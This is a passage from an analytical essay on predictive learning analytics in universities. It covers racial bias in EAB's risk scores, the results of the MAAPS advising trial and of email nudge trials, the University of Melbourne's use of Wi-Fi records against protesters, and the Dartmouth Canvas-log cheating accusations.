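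*Beyond Grades* (Anido-Rifón et al., 2026) reported much stronger results from the University of Colima in Mexico. Its deep-learning model used 26 features from the university's learning and assessment platforms to predict five indicators, including missing assignments, procrastination and exam performance. The model explained 98 per cent of the variation across 4,230 student-course records, which is remarkably high for human behaviour. The indicators presumably come from the same platforms as the features, so the first thing to check is whether the two overlap in time. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) calls for making this check an explicit part of any model comparison.

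More data do not always help. Paz reports that in an engineering programme, information about which courses had students in common added little to a model that already included early grades and the required order of courses.

### Race in the Navigate scores

In March 2021 Feathers reported that Navigate's models at several large public universities used race to predict which students would leave. The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021) summarises the findings at four of them: Texas A&M, the University of Houston, the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The software there rated Black students "high risk" at up to four times the rate of White students. The Markup's follow-up, *Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation*, gives the range as double to quadruple. Zona-M's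 *Schools keep using algorithms they don't understand* (2021) quotes The Markup's figures for one of the universities, where Black women were 2.8 times as likely as White women to be labelled high risk, and Black men 3.9 times as likely as White men.

Some administrators did not know that race was a variable. Representatives of Texas A&M, Massachusetts and Milwaukee told The Markup that they did not know exactly how the models weighed it. Feathers (2020) published his correspondence with the Massachusetts campus in *UMass EAB data request*. The campus replied that it did not have EAB's reports on its own model. EAB asked the university to withhold the reports as trade secrets.

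EAB said in its defence that universities decide which variables to use. Ed Venit, an executive at the company, said the option to include race was meant to "highlight [racial] disparities and prod schools to take action". A spokesperson added that EAB's customers disagreed about the value of demographic data and that the company was reviewing its use with them. Venit's argument has some merit, since a university that wants to help the students its past practices have failed needs to know who they are. But Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit organisation, said in *Universities Use Software That Assigns Race as a High Impact Predictor*, published by The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, that even with the best intentions it takes very few steps to start doing further harm.

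Texas A&M took the risk scores off advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for new models that don't use race. Massachusetts appeared to have hidden the scores from some users, though one professor could still see them, and Houston changed nothing.

Removing race from a model may have less effect than expected. Iris Palmer, an adviser at the think tank New America, told The Markup that algorithms can infer race from combinations of ZIP code, high school and family income. Two earlier studies support her. At a large research university, racial gaps in dropout predictions largely persisted whether or not the model included race. In Virginia's community colleges, leaving out characteristics such as race changed the model's accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

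A higher rate of flags does not prove the flags are wrong. If Black students at a university leave more often, an accurate model will flag a larger share of them. To find out whether a model makes more mistakes about one group than another, researchers need to know what happened to the students afterwards.

### From "risk" to "support level"

The University of Central Florida's *Florida Sunshine Law Request* (2024), a set of records from April of that year, states that EAB now calls the scores "predicted support levels" instead of risk levels. A "high" level means that the student would need a great deal of support from the university to graduate on time in her current major. On time is four years for students who start at the university and three for those who transfer in.

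The new wording addresses Kane and Davis's objection to the word "risk", but it was not much use in Florida for deciding whom to help first. Of 56,763 undergraduates, 29,931 (53 per cent) were at the high level, including 17,051 with a grade average of 3.0 or better.

Fifty-nine per cent of Black students, 54 per cent of Hispanic students, and 50 per cent of White and Asian students were at the high level. These gaps are much smaller than the ones The Markup found, but the comparison means little because, when half of White students are already at the high level, no other group's rate can be more than double theirs. The gap between men (61 per cent) and women (46 per cent) was wider than any of the racial gaps. The differences by race and sex also combined, with 69 per cent of Black men and 43 per cent of White women at the high level.

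### Which students the models get wrong

Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, could count wrong predictions because their data recorded whether students had earned a degree. They used a nationally representative survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002, which had 15,244 records, and studied those who attended four-year colleges. Their models used 27 common features, including family background, grades and school characteristics, to predict whether each student would have a bachelor's degree eight years after the expected end of high school. They fitted four types of model to 80 per cent of the students, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 30 random splits.

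Accuracy averaged 77 per cent, with no significant difference between the types of model. That is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting that every student would earn a degree would have been right for 56 to 73 per cent of students, depending on racial group. The results for one type of model, the random forest, show that the mistakes also differed by group.

| Group | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed |
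|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6% | 73% |
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |

The model underestimated Black and Hispanic students' chances of graduating and overestimated those of White and Asian students. The harm depends on how a university uses the predictions. An admissions office that relied on them would turn away Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated. An advising office would offer such students help they did not need, and would overlook most of the White and Asian students who were going to leave.

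*Are algorithms biased in education?*, a study of community colleges, found instead that bias in its models would lead to fewer Black students near the threshold receiving help. Both findings can be true, since a model may flag too many successful Black students overall and still rate those near the threshold as safer than they are. The size of the bias also depended on the threshold. In the model for degree completion, it was more than five times as large when "at risk" meant the lowest-scoring tenth of students as when it meant the lowest-scoring half, while the model for course completion showed the reverse. A university that changes its threshold therefore has to test its scores for bias again.

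The community college study traces part of the bias to the data, which predict success less accurately for Black students, especially new ones. Anahideh told Sparks (2024), in *College-Success Algorithms Often Get It Wrong for Students of Color*, that admission test scores count heavily in such models, but a low score predicts failure less accurately for Black and Hispanic students than for White students.

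Gándara and colleagues then tried four standard corrections, none of which removed the disparities. Giving more weight in training to successful students from disadvantaged groups barely helped. Altering the other features so that they no longer revealed a student's race helped somewhat, mainly for Black students. Adding a fairness requirement when fitting the model worked best across all four of their measures. Training another model to correct the first reduced the gaps in error rates but not the gap in predicted success.

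How much these corrections help depends on the measure. Gándara and Anahideh (2025), in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, report that corrections made while fitting the model cut the share of Hispanic graduates wrongly predicted to fail from 21 to about 2 per cent, a large improvement for one group on one measure. Most corrections lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 per cent, but the method that trains a correcting model raised it by 10 to 17 points, a gain large enough that it needs checking. The survey data are old and the researchers built the models themselves, so error rates in products now on sale may be higher or lower.

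All four corrections require the analyst to know each student's race. A university that deletes race from its data in response to criticism can no longer test its scores for bias or correct them.

### Other students' past as one student's future

EAB explains that a score of 0.7 means that, on average, seven in ten students with that score will return. The score describes the group and does not show whether a particular student will be among those who return. An adviser who sees the number beside a student's name can easily mistake it for a fact about her.

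Some features come from other students' histories. The Milwaukee model includes the average success rate of students in the same major. In EAB's example, if 90 per cent of chemistry students graduate, every chemistry student gets 90 per cent on that feature. A student who changes her major therefore changes her score, even though her academic record is the same. At Central Florida, 96 per cent of students listed as Pre-Finance were at the high support level, against 24 per cent of those in the finance degree. Pre-Finance students presumably still have to qualify for the degree, so part of the gap reflects a real difference in risk, but an able newcomer gets much the same label as other Pre-Finance students.

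Navigate's Major Explorer function also showed advisers how a student's risk might fall if she changed subject. Faculty told The Markup that the software encouraged them to steer high-risk students towards easier majors and away from mathematics and science. Ruha Benjamin, a professor at Princeton, saw this as an old habit of discouraging Black, Latino and Indigenous students, now "armed with 'complex' math". If a student takes such advice and leaves physics, nobody will find out whether she would have passed. The university's records will show one more student like her who did not finish a physics degree, and the next version of the model will be fitted to those records.

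The weights also reflect past conditions. If a university gave its Black students poor support between 2006 and 2018, a model fitted to data from those years will give a Black applicant a lower score even if the support has since improved. Gándara and Anahideh add that the data rarely include influences such as campus climate and family support.

In the scores' defence, an experienced adviser also judges new students by past ones, but from fewer cases and without writing down the weights. A score changes as the student earns grades, so at Milwaukee her own record soon counts for more than her background. EAB warns that its model's features are not causes and recommends against acting on any one of them without other evidence and human judgement.

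Paz observes that risk scores rarely show which help to offer, when, or to whom. For example, one physics student may need more mathematics, another more money and a third no help at all, yet all three could have the same low score.

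## What happens after a student is flagged, and whether it helps

A risk score has no effect on a student until someone acts on it. The university may leave it on a screen that only staff see, send an automatic message, have an adviser call, suggest a different course or major, or block the student from registering until she meets someone. Supporters justify all of these by their results, so it matters whether each one works, as well as how much choice it leaves the student.

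### From a note on a screen to a blocked registration

A dashboard for staff does not pressure the student or limit what she can do. But she cannot correct a flag she does not know about, and her adviser may treat her differently because of it.

A flagged student is free to delete an automatic message. TASO's *Improving student wellbeing using analytics* (2026), a report from a British charity that tests what works in higher education, describes a trial at Northumbria University in which 48 per cent of the at-risk students who were sent an email opened it. A message can also do harm. At a 2018 conference, Mark Milliron, a co-founder of Civitas Learning, described a working mother who received early-warning messages in a month when both her children had flu and she had a big project due at work. According to EdSurge's *When a Nudge Feels Like a Shove* (2018), she said she left college because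 of them. This is a single anecdote, but Milliron had little to gain from telling it, since his company sells student-success technology.

A student can also ignore an adviser's call or decline the help, but how free she is to do so depends on who is calling. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, describes a university where a "student success officer" meets students who are nervous about returning after an absence and goes with them to their first class. A British student can turn down this offer. For international students at the same university, the alert goes to a compliance officer, because the Home Office requires an attendance policy for them, and they get an email from "visa compliance" that they can hardly ignore.

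When an adviser recommends a change of course, the decision is still formally the student's, but the adviser knows the rules better. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) quotes advisers' notes from Georgia State. One adviser agreed that a student who felt uncomfortable in a maths course could withdraw and take it in the summer. Another student wanted a break from maths, but the adviser "strongly encouraged" them to take it in the fall to stay on track, and the student agreed.

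A block on registration takes away students' choice about whether to hear the advice. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* reports that some universities in MAAPS, a large American trial of intensive advising, placed holds on students' accounts until they met their adviser. Some students would welcome being required to attend. One at the University of East Anglia told interviewers for the TASO report that they, like many students, do not seek help even when they need it, and that a forced meeting makes students face the problem. A staff member there who had held about 500 meetings was less hopeful, and estimated that a student who promised to re-engage had about a 50/50 chance of doing so.

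A flag can also lead to a grant. Georgia State monitors students' unpaid balances and automatically awards up to $2,500 to clear them so that the students can stay enrolled. Ithaka S+R concluded from an earlier evaluation that these grants shortened the time recipients took to finish and reduced the debt they took on afterwards. The program needs only billing and payment records, not data on how students study, and it gives students an option they did not have.

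### Wisconsin's LAVA pilot

In 2023 the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested a staff dashboard called Learner Activity View for Advisors, or LAVA, on about 2,800 students. According to *UW-Madison students enrolled in data monitoring experiment without ability to opt out*, a report in the student newspaper The Daily Cardinal, LAVA flagged a student who, in two or more classes, was in the bottom quarter for grades or had an assignment more than five days overdue. Advisers saw these indicators but not the assignments themselves.

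An adviser can explain these rules in a sentence, which isn't possible with most risk scores. But the grade rule is flawed because every class has a bottom quarter, however well its students do. If a student takes four classes and her rank in each is unrelated to her rank in the others, she has a 26 per cent chance of being in the bottom quarter of at least two. Dorothea Salo, who teaches information security at the university, pointed out that a student in the bottom quarter of an advanced course might well have a B average or better.

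An email told students and instructors that they could not opt out. The university's IT department said the project team had worked with campus governance groups and data authorities to follow policies and laws. That explains why the university thought it could include everyone, but not why it had to include a student who objected. Salo said she could not consider the pilot ethical because students "didn't get a chance to say no here". She added that researchers planning to publish such a study would have needed approval from the university's ethics board, but an internal project gets less scrutiny.

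### Course Signals and its retention claims

Purdue's Course Signals showed students their status directly, as a red, yellow or green light, and left them to decide what to do. e-Literate's *Instructure DIG and Student Early Warning Systems* treats Signals as the archetype of the early-warning system and says its creators first aimed to keep students from dropping courses. Purdue then made the larger claim that students who took Signals courses, especially two or more, were much more likely to stay at the university.

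In 2013 two critics, Mike Caulfield and Alfred Essa, argued that the cause could run the other way. Students who leave early have less time to take Signals courses, so those who have taken several must have stayed. Suppose 1,000 students start, 200 leave after the first term, and Signals has no effect on anyone. In each term, half of the students happen to take one Signals course. Of the 800 who return, 200 will have taken one in both terms. The return rate for those 200 is 100 per cent, while for the 300 students who never took a Signals course it is 67 per cent. Signals appears to improve the return rate, but the gap comes entirely from how the students are grouped.

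Despite the criticism, Signals' coloured lights may well have helped some students, but Purdue's comparison could not show whether they did. A fair test would have grouped students by whether they took a Signals course in their first term, before anyone had left, and preferably assigned them to those courses at random.

### The MAAPS trial

Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS) was a randomized trial led by Georgia State with a grant from the US Department of Education. Renick, its principal investigator, invited Ithaka S+R to evaluate it independently. In the summer of 2016, 11 large public universities identified about 20,000 students who had low incomes, were the first generation in their families to go to college, or both. Ithaka S+R chose 10,946 of them at random and randomly assigned each to intensive or usual advising. After it removed students who turned out to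 be ineligible, 5,239 were in the intensive advising group and 5,250 in the control group.

The evaluators, Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis (2023), emailed students on the third day of term to tell them they were in a study, but not which group they were in, and let them opt out. The students who opted out and the few who died together made up 4.3 per cent of the sample. Northumbria asked students to opt in to its trial, and only 54 per cent did. A university can therefore let students opt out, which Wisconsin did not do, and still keep nearly everyone's data.

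Each advised student had a dedicated adviser, who usually had no more than 150 students at the start. The adviser worked with the student on a personal degree plan, received early alerts based partly on analytics, and contacted the student when something went wrong. Advisers of control students usually had more students, held shorter meetings and made less unprompted contact. Ten universities ran the programme for three years. Georgia State continued for six, according to most of the evaluation, although one passage gives spring 2020 as the end of advising there.

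The results after six years are below. "Still in education" means the student had graduated or was enrolled at least half time at any institution. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the advising had no effect.

| Students | Outcome | Usual advising | MAAPS advising | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 universities (10,037) | Graduated | 70% | 70% | 0.69 |
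| All 11 universities | Graduated or still in education | 77% | 76% | 0.11 |
| Georgia State (964) | Graduated | 61% | 68% | 0.02 |
| Georgia State | Graduated or still in education | 72% | 77% | 0.12 |
| Black students at Georgia State (418) | Graduated | 55% | 70% | 0.002 |
| Other students at Georgia State (520) | Graduated | 68% | 69% | 0.82 |
| University of California, Riverside (995) | Graduated or still in education | 85% | 80% | 0.06 |

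Across all 11 universities, MAAPS advising did not raise graduation rates. The sample was large enough that a gain of three percentage points would probably have shown up. First-generation students in the advised group were slightly less likely to be still in education, but further analysis suggested that this was due to chance.

Georgia State was the exception. Schechtman and colleagues report that after four years, its advised students had grade averages 0.16 points higher than the control group's and had earned about six more credits, roughly two courses. After six years, their graduation rate was seven percentage points higher.

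The evaluators tested two outcomes at each of 11 universities and counted any p-value below 0.10 as significant, so they could expect about two significant results by chance alone. They found two, the gain at Georgia State and the loss at Riverside. I would not read much into the Riverside result, which rests on 38 control students and 20 advised students who were still enrolled in the last term. Georgia State's gain is more believable because it followed earlier gains in grades and credits and has a lower p-value.

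Ithaka S+R attributes the lack of effect outside Georgia State mainly to poor implementation and the pandemic. Eight universities gave students a MAAPS adviser in addition to their existing adviser, and students often preferred the one they already had. A few universities could not get an alert system working in the first half of the programme, and six had lost advisers or other staff by the end of the second year. Georgia State already had central advising and good alerts, so it could make the MAAPS adviser the student's only one. These explanations are plausible, and they mean that a university buying the software should not expect Georgia State's result.

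The gain there came almost entirely from Black students, although the alerts do not use race. Ithaka S+R suggests that Black students benefited partly because they received more advising. They averaged 23 contacts over four years against 21 for other advised students, which seems a small difference to explain why they gained 15 points and the others gained one. The evaluators also checked whether alerts had steered Black students away from science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and found that 16 per cent of them majored in those fields, the same share as other students. A better check would compare advised Black students with Black students in the control group, since steering could have lowered the share only among those who were advised.

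### What advisers knew that the software did not

Georgia State's advisers logged their work in detail, which allowed Schechtman and colleagues, some of whom work for the university, to study how the advisers used their judgement. In the first four years, five advisers held 5,269 meetings with students in the advised group. For each meeting, they recorded which of 20 listed actions they had taken, such as correcting a schedule or sending the student to an instructor. They also wrote 1,888 comments.

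The comments contain many details that no administrative database would hold. One student had a health condition that made long walks difficult, so the adviser looked for classes close together. Another was living with friends and relatives because the family had no permanent home. A third had stopped attending and said they did not have the books. A fourth was at college under pressure from their father, and the adviser looked for classes that would inspire the student. These students chose to tell an adviser these things and could have said less. Schechtman and colleagues note that collecting such details as structured data would raise privacy concerns that a conversation avoids.

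To test whether this knowledge mattered, the researchers paired students whose records at entry were nearly identical and checked whether the advisers' actions still predicted grades or re-enrolment. If an action did, either the adviser knew something relevant that the records lacked or the action itself changed the result. Five of the 20 kinds of action passed this test. They made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions analysed, so the researchers estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly "expertly targeted".

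The estimate is probably too high. It counts every use of a kind of action that passed, including routine uses. The researchers also had no access to the risk scores and compared students only on their records at entry, not on grades earned later. An adviser who responded to a failed first-term course would therefore appear to have private knowledge, even if the alert system had flagged the same course.

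Three of the five actions were associated with worse results: telling students to make an appointment, correct their schedule or take warnings about their progress seriously. The advice might have hurt students, but the comments suggest that advisers gave it to those already in trouble, many of whom had missed earlier appointments. A recommended schedule was associated with returning the next term, partly because students who plan to return tend to ask for one. Actions in the first year did not predict graduation four years later. So advisers clearly used knowledge that the records lacked, but Schechtman and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, and it cannot show that this produced Georgia State's higher graduation rate.

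### Prediction without more advising

MAAPS combined alerts with lighter caseloads, degree planning and more frequent contact. Its control group at Georgia State also received advice based on data and unprompted outreach, but less intensively. The seven-point gain therefore measures the effect of extra advising on top of alerts, and the effect of the alerts alone could be larger or smaller.

*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (2022) describes a Dutch trial that came closer to isolating the effect of prediction. Researchers at a large university gave student counsellors risk information about individual first-year students and used random assignment to measure what difference it made. They found that the system identified at-risk students accurately, but that counselling with its help neither reduced dropout nor improved results. They suggest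 that counsellors may also need feedback they can act on and recommendations for how to help students.

Staff may also not use the scores. *Advising the Whole Student*, an interview study at an American public university, found that advisers rejected analytic tools because the tools were hard to use and caused moral discomfort, and because advisers believed predictive measures violated their duty to understand the student as a whole.

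Automatic messages are the cheapest way to act on a score, and they have done poorly in trials. In the TASO report's Staffordshire trial, 2,277 first-year students were split at random, and students in one group got a phone notification pointing to support if their attendance fell below 60 per cent. They did not attend classes, log in or use support services more than the others. A data error caused some students to miss a second notification, so the trial may understate the effect. One student was angry about being watched, although staff found most others receptive.

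At East Anglia, students with low attendance received an email of either about 700 words or about 100. More students confirmed reading the short one (28 per cent against 8), but attendance was no different. Since everyone with low attendance received an email, the trial cannot show whether either version was better than sending none. At Northumbria, the university emailed students flagged either by a wellbeing survey or by an analytics system that used attendance, LMS log-ins and library activity. Neither approach led to more students seeking support than in a control group that received no email.

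TASO's *Using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* (2024) introduces two earlier British trials, in which Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam universities sent some at-risk students an email and gave others an email followed by a phone call. Wonkhe's *Learning analytics are a part of the what works toolkit* reports that engagement afterwards was "pretty much identical" in the two groups. Each university measured engagement with its own learning analytics system, so a student who felt better after the call but clicked no more often would not count as a success. Omar Khan, TASO's chief executive, said of the 2026 trials that "there is no substitute for human connection", according to Times Higher Education's *Student well-being ‘nudges’ have ‘no measurable impact’* (2026), but the earlier trials suggest that one call from a stranger may not provide it.

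*Keeping an Eye on Students* (Berens, Henao and colleagues, 2026) reports a German trial that emailed warnings to students whom a model had identified as likely to drop out. The trial found no significant effect on average, but students who had been active before the warning, particularly outside science and technology, registered for up to two fewer exams and got slightly better grades. Registering for fewer exams looks like a sensible decision made with better information, which is what defenders of early warnings hope for. Inactive students did not respond, and in programmes with a fixed structure the probability of dropping out rose slightly.

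### Whether the benefits justify the monitoring

The best evidence that monitoring helps comes from Indiana University. *Incorporating an LMS Learning Analytic into Proactive Advising* (Rust and Motz, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 458 students who had not yet entered a major, in which a simple measure of activity in Canvas was used to choose which students advisers should contact. The treatment group had term grade averages nearly a third of a point higher than the control group's, fewer of their courses ended in a D, an F or a withdrawal, and their odds of continuing to the next semester were 80 per cent higher.

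An 80 per cent increase in the odds of continuing can mean a much smaller increase in the share of students who continue. If 80 per cent of the control group had continued, the odds would have been four to one, and raising them by 80 per cent would give 7.2 to one, or 88 per cent of students. That would still be a large effect for a few messages and meetings. Unizin's *Supporting advisers with LMS data* reports that contacted students also handed in more assignments and spent more active minutes in Canvas, which is how one would expect the outreach to work.

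The experiment was small, took place only at Indiana University and followed students only into the next semester. The university piloted the approach in autumn 2020, when the pandemic had moved much teaching online and Canvas activity probably captured more of a student's work than it does in a normal year. The experiment compared outreach with no such outreach, so it shows that the whole package worked but not how much the score contributed. Coaching can work by itself. Ithaka S+R's *Testing the Impact of Proactive Advising* cites a randomised study by Eric Bettinger and Rachel Baker in which intensive, proactive coaching raised the share of students who stayed.

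Defenders reply that no university has enough advisers to coach everyone. *Promising Practices for Management* (ACSES, 2024) is an Australian brief based on a trial with first-year students. It accordingly advises managers to flag students early from LMS data and to consider moving money away from untargeted campaigns. This argument is good when flagging leaves far fewer students to coach, but weaker in cases like the one in *Academically at risk BCom students* (Ho et al., 2026), where 901 of 1,800 Australian commerce students counted as at risk.

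The argument is also stronger for some kinds of data than for others. Georgia State's higher graduation rate is not evidence for recording clicks, library visits or Wi-Fi connections, because the university's alerts do not use them. Indiana's experiment supports using LMS activity early in a term. The evidence for predicting distress from such data is poor. Of the 3,093 Northumbria students identified as at risk by the survey or the analytics, only 261 (8 per cent) were identified by both.

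Staffing may matter more than any of this. Georgia State cut its caseload from 700 students per adviser to 300 before anyone could credit its software with results, and MAAPS halved it again for the advised group. To test the value of the risk scores, a university could give two groups of students the same number of advisers. Advisers in one group would use the scores to choose whom to call, and advisers in the other would use something simpler, such as a failed midterm. None of these trials made that comparison.

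## How student data are reused for discipline, or stolen

Universities collect most student records for ordinary reasons, such as running a network or a course. Reusing them for a new purpose, known as function creep, needs no plan because the university already holds the records, most of them carry a username, and a search may take only a few hours of staff time. An investigator can see last week's Wi-Fi log just by asking a colleague, whereas following a student around campus would take effort that the investigator would have to justify to somebody.

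Reusing student data isn't always wrong. Few people would object if a university checked its Wi-Fi records to find a missing student, and officials who ignored evidence they already held about an assault would be expected to justify it. Reusing data for discipline is harder to defend because the university gathers the evidence, brings the charge and decides the outcome.

### Wi-Fi records and a sit-in at Melbourne

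In 2016 Australian news organisations reported that the University of Melbourne was tracking people through its Wi-Fi. The university replied that it was studying how intensively people used its buildings, that it looked only at aggregate data, and that there was "no way of identifying them individually". It would need people's permission to identify them. Academics warned at the time that the purpose of the tracking could change.

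In August 2025 the privacy regulator for the Australian state of Victoria, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), published its *Investigation into the use of surveillance by the University of Melbourne*. The report describes how protesters occupied the Arts West building in May 2024 and said they would stay until the university met their demands. The sit-in disrupted classes, and a safety inspection found overcrowding and obstructed emergency exits, so the university closed the building. On 20 May it ordered everyone to leave, posting the order online and reading it over the public address system. The last protesters left on 22 May.

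Someone proposed using the Wi-Fi records on 20 May, and the university authorised it the same day, mostly by word of mouth. Staff began with the usernames of people who had logged on in the building between 20 and 23 May. They looked up those students' card photographs and compared them with faces on security camera (CCTV) footage from around the time each person had connected. Wi-Fi records give a name and a rough location but do not show who was holding the phone. The card photographs let staff match those names to faces in the footage.

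The university identified 22 students in this way and brought misconduct proceedings against 20 of them for disobeying the order and misusing university property. It upheld at least one allegation against 19 students, who each received a "reprimand and caution", and dismissed the remaining case. It also searched the email accounts of 10 staff members, using 16 search terms, and gave three employees written warnings.

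### Why the regulator objected to the Wi-Fi and not the cameras

Rachel Dixon, the deputy commissioner responsible for privacy, first asked whether the university had told people that it might use their Wi-Fi location in this way. The university pointed to five documents. Three, the property policy and two privacy statements, did not mention Wi-Fi location at all. The Wi-Fi terms of use mentioned monitoring for investigations, but only investigations into whether someone had used the network itself to break a law or university policy. A technical fault had probably stopped the terms from appearing to new users since April 2023, and the university's general counsel did not know this when she gave her advice on the day of the order. Dixon concluded that students could not have made an informed choice about whether to connect during the sit-in.

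Dixon then asked whether the use matched the purpose of collection. The university argued that investigating any kind of misconduct had been one of its purposes from the start. She rejected this because the university had collected location data continuously from every connected user and had never before used them to locate someone for a misconduct case. In her view, it collected the data to run and secure the network. Victorian law permits some secondary uses, including related ones that people would reasonably expect. The university did not explain how locating protesters was related to running a network, and its 2016 statements had given people good reason to expect that it would not use the data this way.

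The university's remaining argument was that the data were necessary for investigating unlawful activity. Dixon accepted that the students' alleged breaches of university regulations could count as unlawful, but she took "necessary" to mean proportionate. The university told her that the sit-in had affected 814 classes and 16,950 students. It also claimed that without the Wi-Fi data it would have had to search far more CCTV footage, with more intrusion and a greater risk of accusing the wrong person. She agreed that the data probably saved time and labour, but thought the good order of the university did not justify secretly turning a network service into a way of locating people. She wrote that her view would have been the same whether or not the university could have identified everyone by other means.

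Mistaken identity deserves more weight than it gets in this reasoning. A false accusation seriously harms a student, and two independent records are safer than one. But the argument supports using Wi-Fi data to check an identification that someone has already made. Melbourne started with the Wi-Fi list, so it examined people's locations before it had any other reason to suspect them.

The use of the cameras was lawful because the university had installed them to detect unlawful or antisocial behaviour and to manage its property, had told students so, and used the footage for that purpose. A camera that records a person's face may well be more intrusive than a list of access points, so the legal difference depended more on purpose and notice than on how much each record revealed. A university could therefore satisfy the law fairly easily next time by announcing a broader purpose in advance.

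Dixon classed the breaches as serious, which allowed her to issue a compliance notice, a formal order to take specified steps by a deadline. She decided against issuing one because the university had cooperated and had already taken, or promised to take, the steps she would have ordered. These included writing a surveillance policy and stating plainly in the Wi-Fi terms that the university might use location data in misconduct cases. She remained concerned and said she would keep asking for evidence of progress. The student protest group U4P told the student magazine Farrago that the decision was "deeply disappointing".

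The University of Melbourne admitted that it could have given clearer notice but otherwise stood by its actions. Its chief operating officer, Katerina Kapobassis, said in a statement that the use of the data was "reasonable and proportionate" given the need to keep people safe and to continue teaching and research.

### The dispute over Melbourne's new rules

The promised changes led to a second dispute. From March 2025 the university asked students to accept or decline Wi-Fi terms that explicitly allowed it to locate them. The Human Rights Law Centre's *University of Melbourne urged to drop repressive anti-protest and surveillance policies* describes a joint letter in which the Centre, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International objected that the terms allowed surveillance of every user without any suspicion of wrongdoing. Better notice fixed one of the faults in the earlier case, but the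 terms still allowed a use of the data that students had not expected in 2024.

In April 2026 the student union responded to a draft of the surveillance policy. UMSU's *Feedback on the proposed Surveillance Policy* (2026) welcomed the plan for a public register but called the draft little more than an internal authorisation framework. The union's main objections were that:

- a "legitimate University purpose" could cover almost anything, and the draft did not require staff to consider less intrusive methods first;
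- only senior university staff would approve new surveillance;
- officials could give standing approval for uses outside the register;
- the draft did not forbid surveillance of lawful protest.

The union also described what it says is a real case, involving a student it gave the pseudonym Noah Rodriguez. He had no internet at home and used the campus every day. By his account, he asked a security guard whether he could enter Arts West, was told he could, and worked on an assignment with his headphones on until class. Weeks later he received a misconduct notice, with a document that set out his location and Wi-Fi use. He explained himself, but the committee found against him, and he now spends less time on campus.

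This is the union's account, and it seems to conflict with OVIC's finding that on 20 May security staff told people asking to enter that they should not. Perhaps he arrived on a different day, or one guard gave the wrong answer. The Wi-Fi record cannot settle the matter, because it shows that his phone was in the building, which he never denied, but not what the guard told him or why he was there.

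The University of Melbourne adopted its surveillance policy and approved the policy's register in July 2026. According to the university's *Surveillance Policy* page, the policy introduces no new surveillance and aims to prevent "scope creep". Any new surveillance method needs a privacy assessment and approval from senior staff, who must consider human rights and proportionality. Using other personal information to investigate misconduct also needs explicit approval, unless the register already covers it. The university knows of no other university in Victoria with such a policy.

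The University of Melbourne's *Register of Approved Surveillance Activities* allows staff to combine video with door-access and network data to find where a person or device was when investigating unauthorised access, or to confirm someone's identity when investigating possible misconduct. This is close to the method the university used in 2024, with the condition that it must be "reasonably proportionate". Students can now read about it beforehand, which is an improvement. Unless somebody complains, the university decides what is proportionate, a question on which it and the regulator disagreed. The register does set one firm limit, that the university's video software may search footage for objects such as bags and vehicles but may not recognise faces.

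Consultation also led the university to narrow the policy. The student union had asked for the policy to cover monitoring for academic integrity, but the university excluded it. It argued that academic rules already govern such cases and that students can reasonably expect it to use technology to detect cheating.

Police requests also receive lighter treatment. OVIC describes law-enforcement requests for CCTV footage as a common situation that the university's security procedures cover. Yet the surveillance policy excludes assistance to law enforcement where this is reasonably necessary, and lets outside agencies use surveillance information when the law permits or requires it. The union had asked the university to publish yearly totals of such disclosures. Without them, students cannot tell how often the police ask for footage.

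### Canvas logs at Dartmouth's medical school

A cheating investigation at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire shows how such a search can go wrong. In January 2021 a lecturer at its Geisel School of Medicine reported possible cheating in remote exams. The school required students to run software that blocked study materials on their exam device, but also to keep a second device nearby. According to The New York Times' *Online Cheating Charges Upend Dartmouth Medical School* (2021), administrators suspected that some students had opened Canvas on the second device. They asked technical staff to check the Canvas records for 18 exams taken by all first- and second-year students, more than 3,000 sittings in total.

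The staff looked for student accounts that were active on a course home page during an exam and then on a study page related to a question. They found 38 possible cases. A committee dropped some of them, partly because one professor had told students to use Canvas, and accused 17 students in March. The students received spreadsheets with times and page names. Some said they had less than 48 hours to respond and two minutes to speak at an online hearing. The committee did not give the students the wording of the questions or their complete Canvas logs.

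The school dismissed seven of the 17 cases and punished the other ten students. Three faced expulsion, and others faced suspension or had to repeat a year at a cost of nearly $70,000. Nine had pleaded guilty. One of them, Sirey Zhang, said that he had not cheated but that the student affairs office had suggested he would do better if he expressed remorse. The dean, Duane Compton, denied that the office had advised students who protested their innocence to plead guilty. He argued that dismissing so many cases showed how careful the committee had been, but the dismissals also mean that at least 41 per cent of the school's accusations failed.

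In June 2021 the school dropped every charge. NHPR's *Dartmouth Drops Cheating Charges Against Medical Students* reports that Compton apologised, citing new information from the company that supplies Canvas, and promised in-person exams for the following year. The logs could not distinguish students who had cheated from those who had left a phone switched on. The reversal does not prove that nobody cheated, and a medical school has good reason to investigate.

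### How an idle phone can look like cheating

When a student taps a link to lecture slides, her phone sends Canvas a request, and Canvas records her account, the page and the time. Her phone can send similar requests without her, because an app may fetch new course material in the background or an open browser page may reload itself. Canvas records these requests under her name too, even if she is sitting an exam with the phone in her bag. The New York Times analysed the Canvas software and found that it sometimes generated activity data when nobody was using a device. Geisel students said they often had dozens of Canvas pages open and rarely logged out.

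The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2021), an American digital-rights group, examined logs sent by a student advocate and found signs of automatic activity. Devices had requested several files within short periods, some requests came in the same second that the student was typing an exam answer, and many of the files had little to do with the test. A person looking up an answer would be unlikely to do any of these things.

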